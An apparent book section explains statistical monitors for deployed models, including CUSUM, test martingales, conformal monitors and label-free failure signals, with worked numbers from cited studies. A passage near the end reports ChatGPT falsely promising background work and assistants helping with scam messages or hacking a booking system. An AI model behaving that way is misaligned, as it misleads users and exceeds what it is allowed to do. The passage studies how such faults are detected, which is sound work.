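Engineers and statisticians have monitored forecast errors for decades. In 1954, E. S. Page introduced the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Suppose that a model's errors, divided by their forecast standard deviation, have a mean of 0 while the model works, and an engineer worries that the mean might rise to 1. For a normal error z, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between these two possibilities is z − ½. The CUSUM adds these up but never falls below zero:

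Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + zₜ − ½)

While the model works, each error lowers the sum by ½ on average, so the sum stays near zero. After the shift, each error raises it by ½ on average, so it reaches an alarm threshold of 4.6 after about ten observations. The formula requires the distribution of the errors before and after the change. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) objects that in practice we usually don't know these distributions.

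Mike West and Jeff Harrison's monitor, which dates from 1986, needs no specific idea of how the model might fail. It compares the model's forecast with an artificial alternative that has the same centre but is more spread out. H is the probability density of the outcome under the model divided by its density under the alternative. If the standard deviation is 1 under the model and 3 under the alternative, then

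H = 3 exp(−4z²/9)

An error of 0 gives H = 3, which favours the model, and an error of 3 gives H = 0.05, which is strong evidence against it. The monitor also keeps a running product L of recent values of H and restarts it whenever it reaches 1 or more. If the error is 2 on four consecutive days, L falls to 0.51, 0.26, 0.13 and 0.07. This is another form of CUSUM, because −log L adds up the evidence against the model in the same way.

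*Scalable Bayesian modeling, monitoring and analysis of dynamic network flow data* (2016) applies the method to readers moving between sections of the Fox News website. If H for a single count is 0.1 or less, the monitor treats the count as a possible outlier and leaves it out. If L falls to 0.1, or a run of weaker evidence reaches four observations, the model temporarily gives much less weight to old data so that it can adapt. On one morning in February 2015, the monitor intervened three times during a surge in traffic to the World section, and twice more after slower drifts.

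With the standard deviations above, a correct model would trigger the rule for single outliers about once in 175 forecasts. That is acceptable here because a false alarm only briefly makes the model less certain. *Bayesian forecasting of multivariate time series* (2019) calls such monitoring arguably the most effective approach, and almost trivial to compute. *Bayesian Outlier Detection for Matrix-variate Models* (2025) adds that it avoids estimating how outliers arise, since the data contain very little information about this.

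Tracking systems have their own version. A Kalman filter estimates the position of something that moves, such as an aircraft, from noisy measurements. At each step it predicts the next measurement, then uses the prediction error, or innovation, to correct its estimate. If ν is the innovation and S its predicted covariance matrix, the normalized innovation squared is

Z = νᵀS⁻¹ν

For a correct filter, Z follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the measurement has dimensions. The test can run during a flight because it does not need the aircraft's true position, as *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) points out.

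But most tracking systems discard measurements with a large Z before using them, a step called gating. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) shows that this biases the test. With two-dimensional measurements and a gate that accepts 95% of them, the accepted values of Z average 1.68 instead of 2, even if the filter is perfect. An engineer who tries to bring the average back to 2 will set the measurement noise too low, and the filter will then reject more good measurements.

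Gating also hides real faults. If the innovations have four times the variance that the filter predicts, Z should average 8, but the accepted values average only 2.6. As a correction, Or compares the average of the accepted values with the average that a gated filter should have.

### Why a repeated 5% test always raises an alarm

A test with a 5% threshold has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time someone runs it. If a hospital runs one every day on that day's data, a false alarm is more likely than not within 14 days, and the chance of a year without one is less than 1 in 100 million. With a threshold of 0.1%, a false alarm becomes more likely than not after about 700 days, but one still comes eventually.

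The chance of a false alarm grows more slowly if each test uses all the data collected so far instead of only the newest, because successive tests overlap. It still reaches about 19% after ten tests and approaches certainty as testing continues. A monitor that runs indefinitely therefore needs a method that guarantees a limit on the chance of a false alarm across all its tests.

### Betting against the model

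Betting provides such a guarantee. Suppose a model gives a 90% interval for each outcome, so that 10% of outcomes should fall outside. A bettor starts with 1 unit of money and stakes it on every forecast. Her wealth is multiplied by 3 if the interval misses and by 7/9 if it doesn't. If the model is right, the expected factor is

0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1

so the bet is fair, and her running wealth is a test martingale. She can't expect to make money unless the model is wrong.

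In 1939, Jean Ville proved that the bettor's chance of ever reaching a wealth of c is at most 1/c. To see why, suppose she stops as soon as she has 100. If she reaches 100 with probability p, her average final wealth is at least 100p. But no stopping rule can raise the average above 1 when every bet is fair, so p is at most 1%. A monitor that raises an alarm at a wealth of 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of giving a false alarm, however long it runs.

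If the interval really misses 30% of the time, the logarithm of her wealth grows on average by

0.3 log 3 + 0.7 log(7/9) = 0.154

per observation. Since log 100 is 4.6, an alarm takes about 30 observations. The factors 3 and 7/9 are 0.3/0.1 and 0.7/0.9, the likelihood ratios between a miss rate of 30% and one of 10%, so this bet works best against that particular error. For a miss rate of 20%, an alarm takes about 250 observations, and at 15% her wealth usually shrinks. The bettor can guard against this by dividing her money among several bets, since the total is still a test martingale.

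A bettor can use any rival forecaster's predictions to bet against the model. Each day, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by the rival's probability for what happened, divided by the model's. For the café customer who ordered tea seven days in a row and then coffee for three, the sequence of drinks did not affect the posterior. But betting with a rival that predicts an 80% chance that she repeats yesterday's drink turns 1 unit of wealth into 22. The result is the same whether the observer planned to record ten days or to stop at the third coffee, so this measure of evidence, unlike a p-value, does not depend on the stopping plan. *Anytime valid and asymptotically optimal inference driven by predictive recursion* (2023) uses a flexible rival that keeps learning, and rejects the model if the rival forecasts significantly better.

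Ville's bound requires the bet to be fair given everything that has happened so far, so a long-run miss rate of 10% is not enough. Suppose the interval misses 55% of the time after a miss but only 5% of the time after a hit. It still misses 10% of the time overall, but the misses cluster. Five in a row multiply the wealth by 243, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 100 is about 15% instead of at most 1%.

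The bettor is also slow to detect a failure that comes after the model has worked well for a long time. While the model is right, her wealth typically shrinks by about 11% per observation. If the miss rate rises to 30% after 1,000 good forecasts, she needs about 790 more observations to reach a wealth of 100, because she first has to win back what she lost.

A CUSUM solves this by measuring how much the wealth has grown since its lowest point. With a threshold of 10,000, it would detect the same change in about 60 observations. The guarantee is weaker, because false alarms will eventually occur and the threshold ensures only that the first takes at least 10,000 observations on average.

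Another solution keeps Ville's guarantee by starting a new bettor at every observation and giving each one a share of the original unit. If the bettor who starts at time t gets 1/(t(t + 1)), the shares add up to 1, and the change after 1,000 forecasts takes about 120 observations to detect. In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) prove that under such a guarantee the detection delay must grow at least logarithmically with the number of observations before the shift. Their version of this method detected shifts in synthetic data and corrupted images two to five times faster than earlier monitors when the shifts came after 4,000 to 8,000 observations.

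### Conformal test martingales

Many deployed models give only a single best guess, with no probabilities to bet against. Conformal methods instead rank each new observation among those seen so far, using a score the user chooses, such as the prediction error. The conformal p-value is roughly the share of scores so far that are smaller than the new one, with ties broken at random. If the observations are exchangeable, every rank is equally likely, and the p-values are independent and uniform. A conformal test martingale is the wealth of someone who bets against the p-values being independent and uniform.

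A common betting strategy, the Simple Jumper, divides the money among three bets. Each p-value p multiplies the money on a bet by 1 + ε(p − ½), where ε is −1, 0 or 1 depending on the bet. A p-value of 0.9 thus multiplies the money on high p-values by 1.4 and the money on low ones by 0.6. At every step, the strategy also redistributes 1% of the money equally among the three bets, so that it can shift to a different bet if the pattern of p-values changes.

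The guarantee requires only exchangeability, so it holds for any prediction algorithm. But an alarm means less than a failed posterior predictive check, because it shows only that something has changed. A model that has been equally wrong since its first day will not set it off.

Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, tested the method on a data set of 4,898 white and 1,599 red wines. They trained algorithms to predict the quality scores of white wines, then gave them red ones. In one experiment with a random forest, which averages many decision trees, the wealth grew to about 10⁷⁰ on red wines but kept falling on further white wines.

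They then measured how soon the alarm came. In each of 1,000 simulations, they trained an algorithm on 1,000 white wines, ran the monitor on 1,000 more white wines, and then switched to red. With an alarm at a wealth of 100, the median number of red wines before the alarm was:

| Prediction algorithm | Score: signed error | Score: absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 55 | 88 |
| Random forest | 70 | 222 |
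| Nearest neighbour | 92 | 192 |
| Support vector regression | 156 | 720 |

The choice of score made as much difference as the choice of algorithm. Signed errors did better than absolute errors, probably because the algorithms erred mostly in one direction on red wines. With support vector regression and absolute errors, at least a quarter of the runs had raised no alarm after 1,000 red wines. The fastest monitor did not use the quality scores and instead measured how far each wine's chemistry lay from the nearest training example. It raised an alarm after a median of 29 wines, so monitoring doesn't always require outcomes.

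In some runs the wealth eventually stopped growing, because the red wines had joined the pool that later wines were compared with and no longer looked unusual. If the monitor doesn't catch a shift early, it may therefore miss it altogether. Comparing every new observation with a fixed reference set avoids this, though the bets then need a penalty for the sampling error in that set.

Long periods without change were a problem here too. After a million observations, the Simple Jumper's median wealth had fallen to 10⁻¹⁷²⁰. Vovk and colleagues therefore combine the simple alarm, which works well early on, with either CUSUM or the related Shiryaev–Roberts statistic. CUSUM takes the largest growth in wealth since any earlier time, while Shiryaev–Roberts adds up the growth since every earlier time.

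They suggest two schedules for retraining. Both use three monitors built from different parts of the training data and act when two agree. In the variable schedule, users choose how long a model should last if nothing changes. For a target of a million observations, the average lifespan in simulations was 1.125 million, but the middle half of the lifespans ran from 320,000 to 1.56 million, which makes retraining hard to plan. In the fixed schedule, users retrain on a set date unless there is strong evidence of a change before then, and the chance of retraining early when nothing has changed is at most 3%.

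The wine data have since become a standard example. *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (2026) describes a hypothetical winery where red wine gets into the white bottling line by mistake. It uses the observations leading up to the alarm to calculate a 90% confidence set for when the mistake happened.

The bets also determine which changes a monitor can detect. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Betting on Moments*, points out that the Simple Jumper tests for changes in the average p-value and may miss changes in spread. If signed errors become larger in both directions, the p-values move towards 0 and 1 but still average one half. A bet that multiplies the wealth by 6p² − 6p + 2 would detect this, since the wealth doubles when p is 0 or 1 and halves when p is ½.

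### PITMonitor

Farran's PITMonitor applies the same idea to probability forecasts. It ranks each new PIT among the earlier ones, sorts the resulting p-values into 100 bins, and bets more on the bins where earlier p-values have fallen most often. It also starts a new bettor at every observation, with the shares 1/(t(t + 1)). Because it tests whether the distribution of the PITs stays the same, it raises no alarm for a stable but badly calibrated model, and it can raise one when a model's calibration suddenly improves.

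Farran tested it on a synthetic regression problem. He trained a neural network on 10,000 observations, then ran it on 10,000 streams, each with 2,500 observations before a shift and 2,500 after. The monitor was set to a false-alarm limit of 5%. He compared it with seven existing detectors at their default settings, including these three:

| Monitor | Alarm before the shift | Mean delay: abrupt shift | Mean delay: gradual shift | Mean delay: spreading local shift |
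|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 77 | 189 | 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 27 | 27 | 115 |
| HDDM_A | 6.0% | 60 | 168 | 2,032 |
| Page–Hinkley | 99.6% | 1 | 6 | 70 |

PITMonitor detected the shift in 96.2% of the streams in all three scenarios. The other 3.8% had a false alarm, so it never failed to raise an alarm. HDDM_A detected only 52.5% of the local shifts. Page–Hinkley's short delays mean little because it had almost always raised an alarm before the shift. Its default settings probably did not suit these data.

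ADWIN, which compares the averages of older and newer data, was better than PITMonitor in every column. The argument for PITMonitor is that its limit on false alarms holds for a stream of any length, while ADWIN's 0.9% false alarm rate was measured over only 2,500 observations. PITMonitor can also detect when a model becomes overconfident without becoming less accurate, and it estimates when the change happened. That estimate was off by an average of 1.2 observations for abrupt shifts and 6.8 for gradual ones, but 1,839 for local shifts, where the change came in several stages. All the streams were stable before the shift, so the experiment doesn't show how often PITMonitor would raise false alarms on a stream that naturally fluctuates.

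### WATCH and mild shifts in the inputs

An ordinary conformal monitor may raise an alarm at any change, including harmless ones. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from patients' records. If the hospital starts to see more young adults, whose risk is low and easy to predict, the model will work as well as before and won't need retraining.

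WATCH runs two monitors side by side. One looks only at the inputs. When it detects a change, WATCH trains a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones, and uses it to estimate

w(x) = g(x)/f(x)

where f is the old distribution of the inputs and g the new one. The main monitor then weights the old scores by w before it ranks the new ones. If young adults have become twice as common, the score of each young adult in the old data counts twice. As long as the reweighted scores look like the new ones, no alarm follows.

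If the main monitor raises an alarm, the input monitor helps explain it. An alarm from the main monitor alone suggests that the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed, for instance because a new microbe is especially dangerous to children. If both monitors detect a change, the new inputs are probably too different from the old ones for reweighting to work, although a poor estimate of w would look the same.

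Prinster and colleagues tested this on survey data about medical spending, with a harmless shift in the inputs after 500 of 3,000 observations. Averaged over 200 runs, the 90% prediction intervals still contained at least 90% of the outcomes after the shift. The ordinary monitor raised an alarm, but WATCH did not. In a test with small photographs, WATCH raised no alarm for slight changes in brightness that set off the ordinary monitor, but it did for severe changes. It also raised no alarm for moderate changes, which is right only if the classifier was still accurate enough for its users.

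When the relationship itself changed, WATCH was no faster than the ordinary monitor. On the medical data, the average delay was 116 observations for WATCH, 115 for the ordinary monitor, and 537 for an alternative that directly tracks how often the intervals miss. Results on bicycle rentals and superconducting materials were similar, so the advantage of WATCH is that it raises fewer unnecessary alarms.

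The first versions of the WATCH paper claimed that the weighted p-values were independent under assumptions that were too weak. Prinster and colleagues later published a counterexample with three observations and added the missing condition that each new observation may depend on which values came before, but not on their order. They say the correction does not affect their experiments. Many real data streams break this condition. For example, today's temperature depends more on yesterday's than on last month's.

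### Monitors that never stopped raising alarms

*When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, 2026) measured what happens when a stream violates the assumptions. The study used three large pretrained forecasting models on five streams of 12,922 to 52,117 steps each, including weather, traffic and electricity data. A Kalman filter corrected the forecasts as new data came in. A conformal test martingale monitored the filter's normalized innovations and raised an alarm when its wealth reached 20, a threshold that should limit false alarms to 5%. Each alarm made the filter adapt faster.

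Han and Qu ran three versions of the system: the full one, one in which alarms did not change how fast the filter adapted, and one that used a simpler learner instead of the filter. With three random seeds each, this made 135 runs, none with deliberately corrupted data. If the assumptions had held, at most about 7 runs should have had a false alarm. All 135 raised alarms, between 18 and 1,340 each.

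Some of these alarms may have been correct, since weather and traffic change and Han and Qu don't claim that the streams were stable. But the scores also depended on each other, because each forecast covered the next 96 steps and consecutive forecasts shared 95 of their 96 outcomes. A surprising value would therefore affect many scores in a row, like the clusters of misses that multiply the bettor's wealth.

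Han and Qu used two controls to look for the cause. First, they gave the monitor artificial scores that were independent of each other. It raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs, so the monitor was working. Then they ran the whole system on artificial data with a smooth, fixed pattern and independent noise. These data did not drift, yet all 60 runs raised alarms, the first within 67 steps. The system's own adaptation must therefore have produced scores that were not exchangeable, although the control doesn't show which part of the system was responsible.

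The alarms also did damage during a brief period in the weather data when the forecasts became much worse. The monitor raised an alarm every 5 to 10 steps, which kept the filter in its fast-adapting state. At the worst moment, the error of one of the three models was 12 times what it would have been without the monitor. With the other two models, the filter broke down completely in all six runs. When Han and Qu tested the parts of the alarm response separately, resetting the filter's uncertainty estimate was enough to cause the breakdown.

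The breakdown also required the system to receive all 96 outcomes immediately, which is unrealistic. When the outcomes arrived 96 steps late, none of the nine runs broke down, but the errors were still larger with the monitor than without it. Even on artificial data with real shifts, the case the monitor was meant to improve, the full system took about 140 steps to adapt, compared with 117 for the filter alone.

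A stricter threshold would not have helped. Han and Qu replayed the same p-values through CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts detectors with thresholds of up to 100,000, and these also raised alarms in all 135 runs. A simpler part of the system, which limits the effect of any single extreme observation, did help. When Han and Qu corrupted 5% of the outcomes in one stream with isolated spikes, the error rose by 332% without this protection and by 15% with it. A fixed cut-off worked at least as well as the martingale, but neither protected the filter against a long stretch of shifted values.

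This study tested one system in one configuration, so it doesn't show that test martingales fail on every time series. One setting also made the filter forget old data more slowly after an alarm, when it was meant to forget faster. A bet against a model's one-step forecasts can be fair even if the data are strongly dependent, provided that the model describes the dependence correctly. A conformal monitor instead assumes that the scores are exchangeable, which a good forecasting model does not guarantee.

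Han and Qu recommend that anyone who claims such a guarantee also report how many alarms the monitor raises on clean data, test the scores for dependence, and run the deployed system on data without shift for as long as it will operate. With a Bayesian model, the analyst can simulate the shift-free data from the posterior predictive distribution and count how many simulated streams set off an alarm. Han and Qu also recommend evaluating the monitor separately from the response to its alarms, because none of the methods they reviewed limits the damage from acting on a false alarm.

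## Signals of failure when outcomes are late or missing

Most of the monitors described so far compare predictions with outcomes, but many outcomes arrive too late for this. A bank may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls this wait a blind period. He reports that card fraud usually comes to light after days or weeks, when customers notice charges they did not make, while clinical outcomes can take months or years. Meanwhile, anyone monitoring the model has to watch something else, such as incoming applications or the model's stated probabilities.

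### When a signal is informative

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) states that a signal of failure must change if and only if the model's performance gets worse. Otherwise it will raise false alarms over harmless changes or miss harmful ones.

Suppose a lender's model is wrong about 5% of salaried applicants and 15% of self-employed ones. If 80% of applicants are salaried, its overall error rate is 7%. The lender then advertises at a large employer, and the salaried share rises to 95%. A monitor that compares new applications with old ones will raise an alarm, although the error rate has fallen to 5.5%.

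Now suppose the mix of applicants stays the same, but the cost of living rises and more salaried borrowers default. The model is now wrong about 15% of them too. The applications and the model's predictions look the same as before, so the monitor raises no alert even though the overall error rate more than doubles.

A better monitor could not solve this problem from applications alone. The overall error rate depends on how common each kind of applicant is and how often the model is wrong about each kind, but applications show only the first. Any method that works without outcomes must therefore assume something about what can change.

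A model's own probabilities can be used to estimate how many errors it will make before outcomes arrive. Suppose a model gives 900 applicants a 10% chance of default and another 100 a 40% chance, and so predicts that all 1,000 will repay. If its probabilities are right, the expected number of errors is 90 + 40 = 130. This method, called confidence-based performance estimation, adjusts correctly when the mix of applicants changes. But if a recession doubles both default rates and the model's probabilities stay the same, the expected number of errors rises to 260 while the estimate remains 130.

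### Proxy signals for a fraud model

Solozobov lists seven kinds of signal that a bank could watch during the blind period. Each has a blind spot:

| Signal | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Distribution of the model's scores | Fraud that gets ordinary-looking scores |
| Distribution of the inputs | Changes in how inputs relate to outcomes |
| The model's uncertainty | Confident errors |
| Disagreement between models | Errors that the models share |
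| Complaints, manual reviews and overrides | Errors that nobody has noticed yet |
| Outcomes that arrive early | Changes in which outcomes arrive early |
| Approximate outcomes from rules or other data | Errors in the approximation, which fraudsters can exploit |

Early outcomes are useful because they are real, but a total estimated from them will be too low if outcomes start taking longer to appear. Suppose 40% of frauds normally come to light within ten days. If customers report 60 frauds from one week's transactions in that time, the bank can expect 150 in total. But if criminals have switched to smaller charges that customers are slower to notice, so that only 20% come to light within ten days, the true total is 300.

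Solozobov tested the monitors of scores, inputs and uncertainty on 590,540 online transactions, of which 3.5% were fraudulent. He trained a simple model on the first 30 days and monitored it over five later periods of 30 days. When he added noise to three of the inputs, the monitors detected the change in all five periods, whether or not he also changed some of the outcomes. But when he relabelled a growing share of the frauds as legitimate and left the inputs unchanged, they detected nothing in any period. By the last period, the model's F1 score, which combines the share of frauds it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, was 0.008 instead of 0.142.

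That failure was bound to happen, since relabelling a transaction doesn't change the data these monitors use. The successes are also less impressive than they look. Solozobov combined the signals with the age and completeness of the known outcomes into one score between 0 and 1. He counted a change as detected if this score was more than 0.05 lower than for the same period without the change, but a real bank has no unaltered copy of its data to compare with. Without an added change, the score still fell from 0.75 to 0.29 over the five periods, largely because the known outcomes became older and scarcer.

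In the first period, the noise also didn't lower the F1 score, which was 0.179 with the noise and 0.178 without it. By Nguyen and colleagues' standard, this detection was therefore a false alarm. Solozobov concludes that banks must still check real outcomes regularly, because changes that don't affect the inputs will probably go unnoticed.

### Disagreement among equally good models

A more selective signal would flag a new input only when the model is likely to be wrong about it. Disagreement between models that fit the training data about equally well can provide one. For example, the straight line and the quadratic from the first section nearly agree between 0 and 1 but are far apart at x = −1. Someone who had fitted both would know that at least one of them was wrong at x = −1 before seeing an outcome there.

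Nguyen and colleagues' method, D3M, gets its alternative models from an approximate posterior over the scores that a neural network gives to each possible answer. It works as follows:

1. Take a batch of m familiar cases that the network did not train on, and record its ordinary prediction ȳᵢ for each.
2. Draw K alternative sets of predictions from the posterior, and find the largest share of cases on which any set differs from the ordinary predictions:

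   φ = maxₖ (1/m) Σ 1[ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ ≠ ȳᵢ]

3. Repeat this for many familiar batches to find the normal range of φ.
4. Compute φ for each new batch, and raise an alarm if it exceeds, say, the 95th percentile of the familiar values.

For example, if φ exceeds 8 patients in 50 for only 5% of familiar batches, a new batch with 14 will set off an alarm. The hospital does not need to keep the training data, which may contain private records. But the 5% limit applies to each batch, so false alarms accumulate with repeated testing.

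At first the alternative predictions mostly agreed with the ordinary ones, because only the network's last layer varied between them. Nguyen and colleagues therefore rescale the probabilities and draw each prediction at random from them. If the rescaled probability that a patient survives is 60%, a random draw will contradict the ordinary prediction about 40% of the time. D3M therefore partly measures the network's uncertainty, and a confident error will rarely trigger it.

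They compared D3M with several other methods on data where the model was known to do worse. The strongest rival overall was Detectron, which needs the training data and has to retrain networks during monitoring. With a 10% limit on false alarms, the two methods detected the failure this often:

| Data | Method | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease at other hospitals | D3M | 38% | 25% | 69% |
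| | Detectron | 24% | 57% | 82% |
| New set of small photographs | D3M | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| | Detectron | 37% | 54% | 83% |
| Lymph-node slides from other hospitals | D3M | 89% | 93% | 99% |
| | Detectron | 97% | 100% | 96% |

D3M is convenient, but its detection rate can vary widely between runs. On the heart data with 50 cases, the standard deviation across ten runs was 33 percentage points, so a hospital that trained it once could get a good monitor or a nearly useless one.

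Nguyen and colleagues also tried D3M on hospital records, using a model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. They trained the model on patients from before 2018 and ran it on data from each later half-year. Its performance hardly changed, and D3M raised few alarms. They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with a growing share of patients outside that age range. Performance clearly fell, and D3M raised the alarm.

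The first result is more informative than the second because it shows that D3M did not flag a harmless change. The age shift was easy to see in the inputs, and every method in the comparison detected it. Neither test covers a disease that becomes deadlier while patients' records look the same. D3M provably detects harmful changes and does not flag harmless ones, but only under assumptions about the kind of change.

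### Rules that outputs should obey

Some errors show up as contradictions in a model's output. If a camera system detects a car in the first and third frames of a video but not in the second, it probably missed a car that was there. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) proposed checking for such contradictions with short pieces of code, called model assertions, that run whenever the model does.

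Another assertion checks whether a self-driving car's camera has found the same objects as its LIDAR, a sensor that measures distances with lasers. A third checks that a model's diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, does not switch back and forth within a few seconds, because European guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal for a diagnosis.

Kang and colleagues tested assertions on television news, self-driving cars, video and heart recordings. Between 88% and 100% of the errors the assertions flagged were real, and each assertion took at most 60 lines of code. The assertions often caught errors that the model made with high confidence, which an uncertainty monitor would miss. Assertions can also catch errors that a model has made from the start, which a conformal monitor cannot.

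These figures show that the alarms are reliable, but they don't measure how many errors the assertions miss. If the camera system overlooks the car in every frame, its output is consistent, and a consistency check won't catch the error. Comparing the camera with LIDAR is a stronger check because the two sensors tend to fail for different reasons, as good instruments do in a test of overidentifying restrictions.

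### Extra outputs in a robot's failure monitor

Engineers can also train a monitor to make several predictions at once, hoping that the extra ones will help it recognise failures. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) found little support for this in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, a study of robots whose neural networks turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They trained a small second network to estimate at each step, from the first network's internal activity, whether the robot was about to fail.

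The small network had two auxiliary heads, which are extra outputs that it learned alongside the failure score. One named the type of failure, such as a bad grasp or a wrong object. The other matched the network's internal state to a short description of what the robot was doing. The table compares versions with and without these heads in simulated tasks that the monitor had not trained on. The numbers combine the share of failures caught in time with the rate of false alarms, and 100 is perfect:

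| Test | Both heads | No heads |
|---|---|---|
| Household tasks, first robot model | 47.9 | 51.1 |
| Household tasks, second robot model | 47.4 | 55.1 |
| New tasks | 40.2 | 42.7 |
| New combinations of familiar elements | 47.0 | 45.0 |
| New skills | 39.0 | 43.6 |

The version without heads did better in four of the five tests, but most of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. Podolinsky and colleagues conclude that neither head gives a consistent benefit for detecting failures. However, training on the failure score improved the naming of failure types by three to four percentage points over a network that learned only to name them.

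These heads are extra training objectives, so the experiment provides little evidence about auxiliary predictions. A robot might predict how much its gripper should weigh after it picks up a mug, and a force sensor could test that auxiliary prediction immediately.

The choice of training data made a clearer difference. The monitor did best when trained on all the steps before a failure and none after it. On the larger of the two simulated benchmarks, other choices reduced the detection score by 24% to 50% on average. When Podolinsky and colleagues could certify a limit on the monitor's false alarms, the limit held in every run on familiar tasks but in only 40% to 86% of runs on unfamiliar ones, depending on its value.

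### Estimated errors and a few purchased outcomes

Since the aim is to detect harmful changes, a monitor could try to track the error rate itself. Solozobov cites Sequential Harmful Shift Detection, a framework that targets only changes that lower performance. When outcomes are unavailable, one way to do this is to train a second model to estimate when the first is wrong, then apply a betting-based statistical test to those estimates.

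Suppose a lender tolerates an error rate of 20%. After each case, someone who bets that the true rate is higher multiplies her wealth by

e = 1 + λ(error − 0.2)

where "error" is 1 if the model was wrong and 0 if it was right, and λ is the size of the bet. As with the earlier bets, an alarm at a wealth of 20 keeps the chance of a false alarm to 5%. But this guarantee disappears if she uses estimated errors and the estimates are too high.

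In *Prediction-Powered E-Values*, Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025) monitored a model that predicts an area's forest type. They gradually corrupted the outcomes so that the model's error rate rose. A monitor that filled in the missing errors with estimates raised the alarm before the true error rate crossed the limit.

Their remedy is to buy a few outcomes at random and use them to correct the estimates. If π is the probability of buying an outcome, and ξ is 1 when someone buys it and 0 otherwise, the corrected factor is

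e(estimate) + [e(outcome) − e(estimate)] × ξ/π

Suppose λ = 0.05 and the lender buys 10% of outcomes. An error multiplies the bettor's wealth by 1.04, and a correct prediction multiplies it by 0.99. If the second model wrongly estimates that a prediction is right, the factor is 0.99 in the nine cases out of ten where the lender doesn't buy the outcome, and 0.99 + 0.05/0.1 = 1.49 in the one case where it does. The average is 1.04, the same as if the lender had bought every outcome. The limit on false alarms therefore holds however bad the estimates are, though bad estimates make the monitor slower.

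The factor must never be negative, so a lender who buys few outcomes has to make small bets. If the lender buys 0.5% of outcomes, λ can be at most about 0.005. If the true error rate then rises to 25% and the estimates are perfect, the wealth reaches 20 after about 12,000 cases, including 60 purchased outcomes. A bettor who used only the purchased outcomes could make larger bets, but she would need about 400 of them to reach 20, or about 81,000 cases.

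In the forest experiment, Csillag and colleagues obtained about 0.5% of the outcomes. Their monitor detected the rising error rate much sooner than one that used only those outcomes, and it raised no alarm when nothing had changed. They corrupted the outcomes but not the inputs, a kind of change that Solozobov's proxy signals never detected.

The method works only if someone can collect outcomes when they are needed. A surveyor can visit a forest, and an investigator can look into a suspicious payment, but nobody can find out in the first month whether a borrower will repay a ten-year loan.

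### Reading users' reactions

Users often react to a language model's mistakes within the same conversation. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI uses these reactions to find faults that nobody thought to test for. Language models searched past ChatGPT conversations, from users whose settings allowed it, for signs that the user's mood had worsened. The models then judged whether ChatGPT had done something wrong that might explain the change, and grouped the problems by theme.

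Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to violate the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. In one case, a user asked about an earthquake, and ChatGPT kept insisting on a different, weaker one. In another, it promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and gave delivery times. A third user asked for a spreadsheet macro in ambiguous terms, ran it, and lost all the data. Sheahan notes that the fault in the macro would have been hard to detect without the user's complaint.

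The judges also detected known differences between OpenAI's models, for example that GPT-5 was less warm than GPT-4o but made fewer untrue statements. Newer judges did better on a test set rated by human experts. GPT-5 found more of the real problems than o3, with fewer false alarms, and o3 did better than o1.

A worsening in the user's mood is a weak signal of a violation, even if violations are twice as likely in those conversations. Suppose mood worsens in 10% of conversations, and judges examine only those. If 10% of the examined conversations and 5% of the rest contain a violation, then 90% of the conversations the judges examine contain no violation, and they miss about 82% of all violations. Some of the upset users will have received a correct answer that they did not want to hear.

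Users also can't react to an error they don't notice. Someone who gets a confident but false answer may leave satisfied, and so may the user in Dragan's example whose assistant hacked a restaurant's booking system. Other users just close the window. Sheahan reports that the judges found some faults that users had apparently missed, but only in conversations already flagged for a change of mood.

Harm to other people is even less likely to show. In one conversation, ChatGPT polished a message asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. Sheahan calls the discovery "a fortunate catch". The judges examined the conversation only because they mistook the distress in the message for the user's own, and they would have missed a scam message that showed no distress.

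The judges can also miss violations if they make the same mistakes as the model, just as two similar fraud models may agree on the same wrong answer. To estimate how many violations don't show up in users' reactions, OpenAI could use the judges to evaluate a random sample of all conversations and ask human experts to check some of the verdicts.

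## From an alarm to a revised model

A monitor's alarm is evidence that a model has failed, but how to respond depends on how likely the alarm is to be right, how harmful a mistake would be, and what kind of failure the evidence suggests.

### How often an alarm is right

Suppose a hospital's infection model fails in 2% of weeks. Its monitor raises an alarm in 90% of those weeks, and also in 5% of the weeks when the model is sound. In 1,000 weeks, the model fails in 20, and the monitor catches 18 of them. It also raises false alarms in 49 of the 980 sound weeks. So only 18 of the 67 alarms, about 27%, occur in weeks when the model has failed.

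An alarm is more likely to be right when the hospital already has a reason to expect a failure. If the hospital has just changed its laboratory equipment and puts the chance of a failure that week at 20%, the same alarm is right 82% of the time.

A second check also helps. Suppose nurses review a random sample of the week's records, and their review is as accurate as the monitor. If both indicate a failure, the probability of one rises from 27% to 87%. This assumes that their errors are independent. If a faulty machine sends results in the wrong units, the monitor and the nurses may both be wrong.

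### What a mistake would cost

Let p be the probability that the model has failed, F the cost of leaving a failed model in use, and N the cost of revising a sound one. Revising is cheaper on average if

pF > (1 − p)N

At 27%, this means that the hospital should revise the model if F is more than 2.7 times N.

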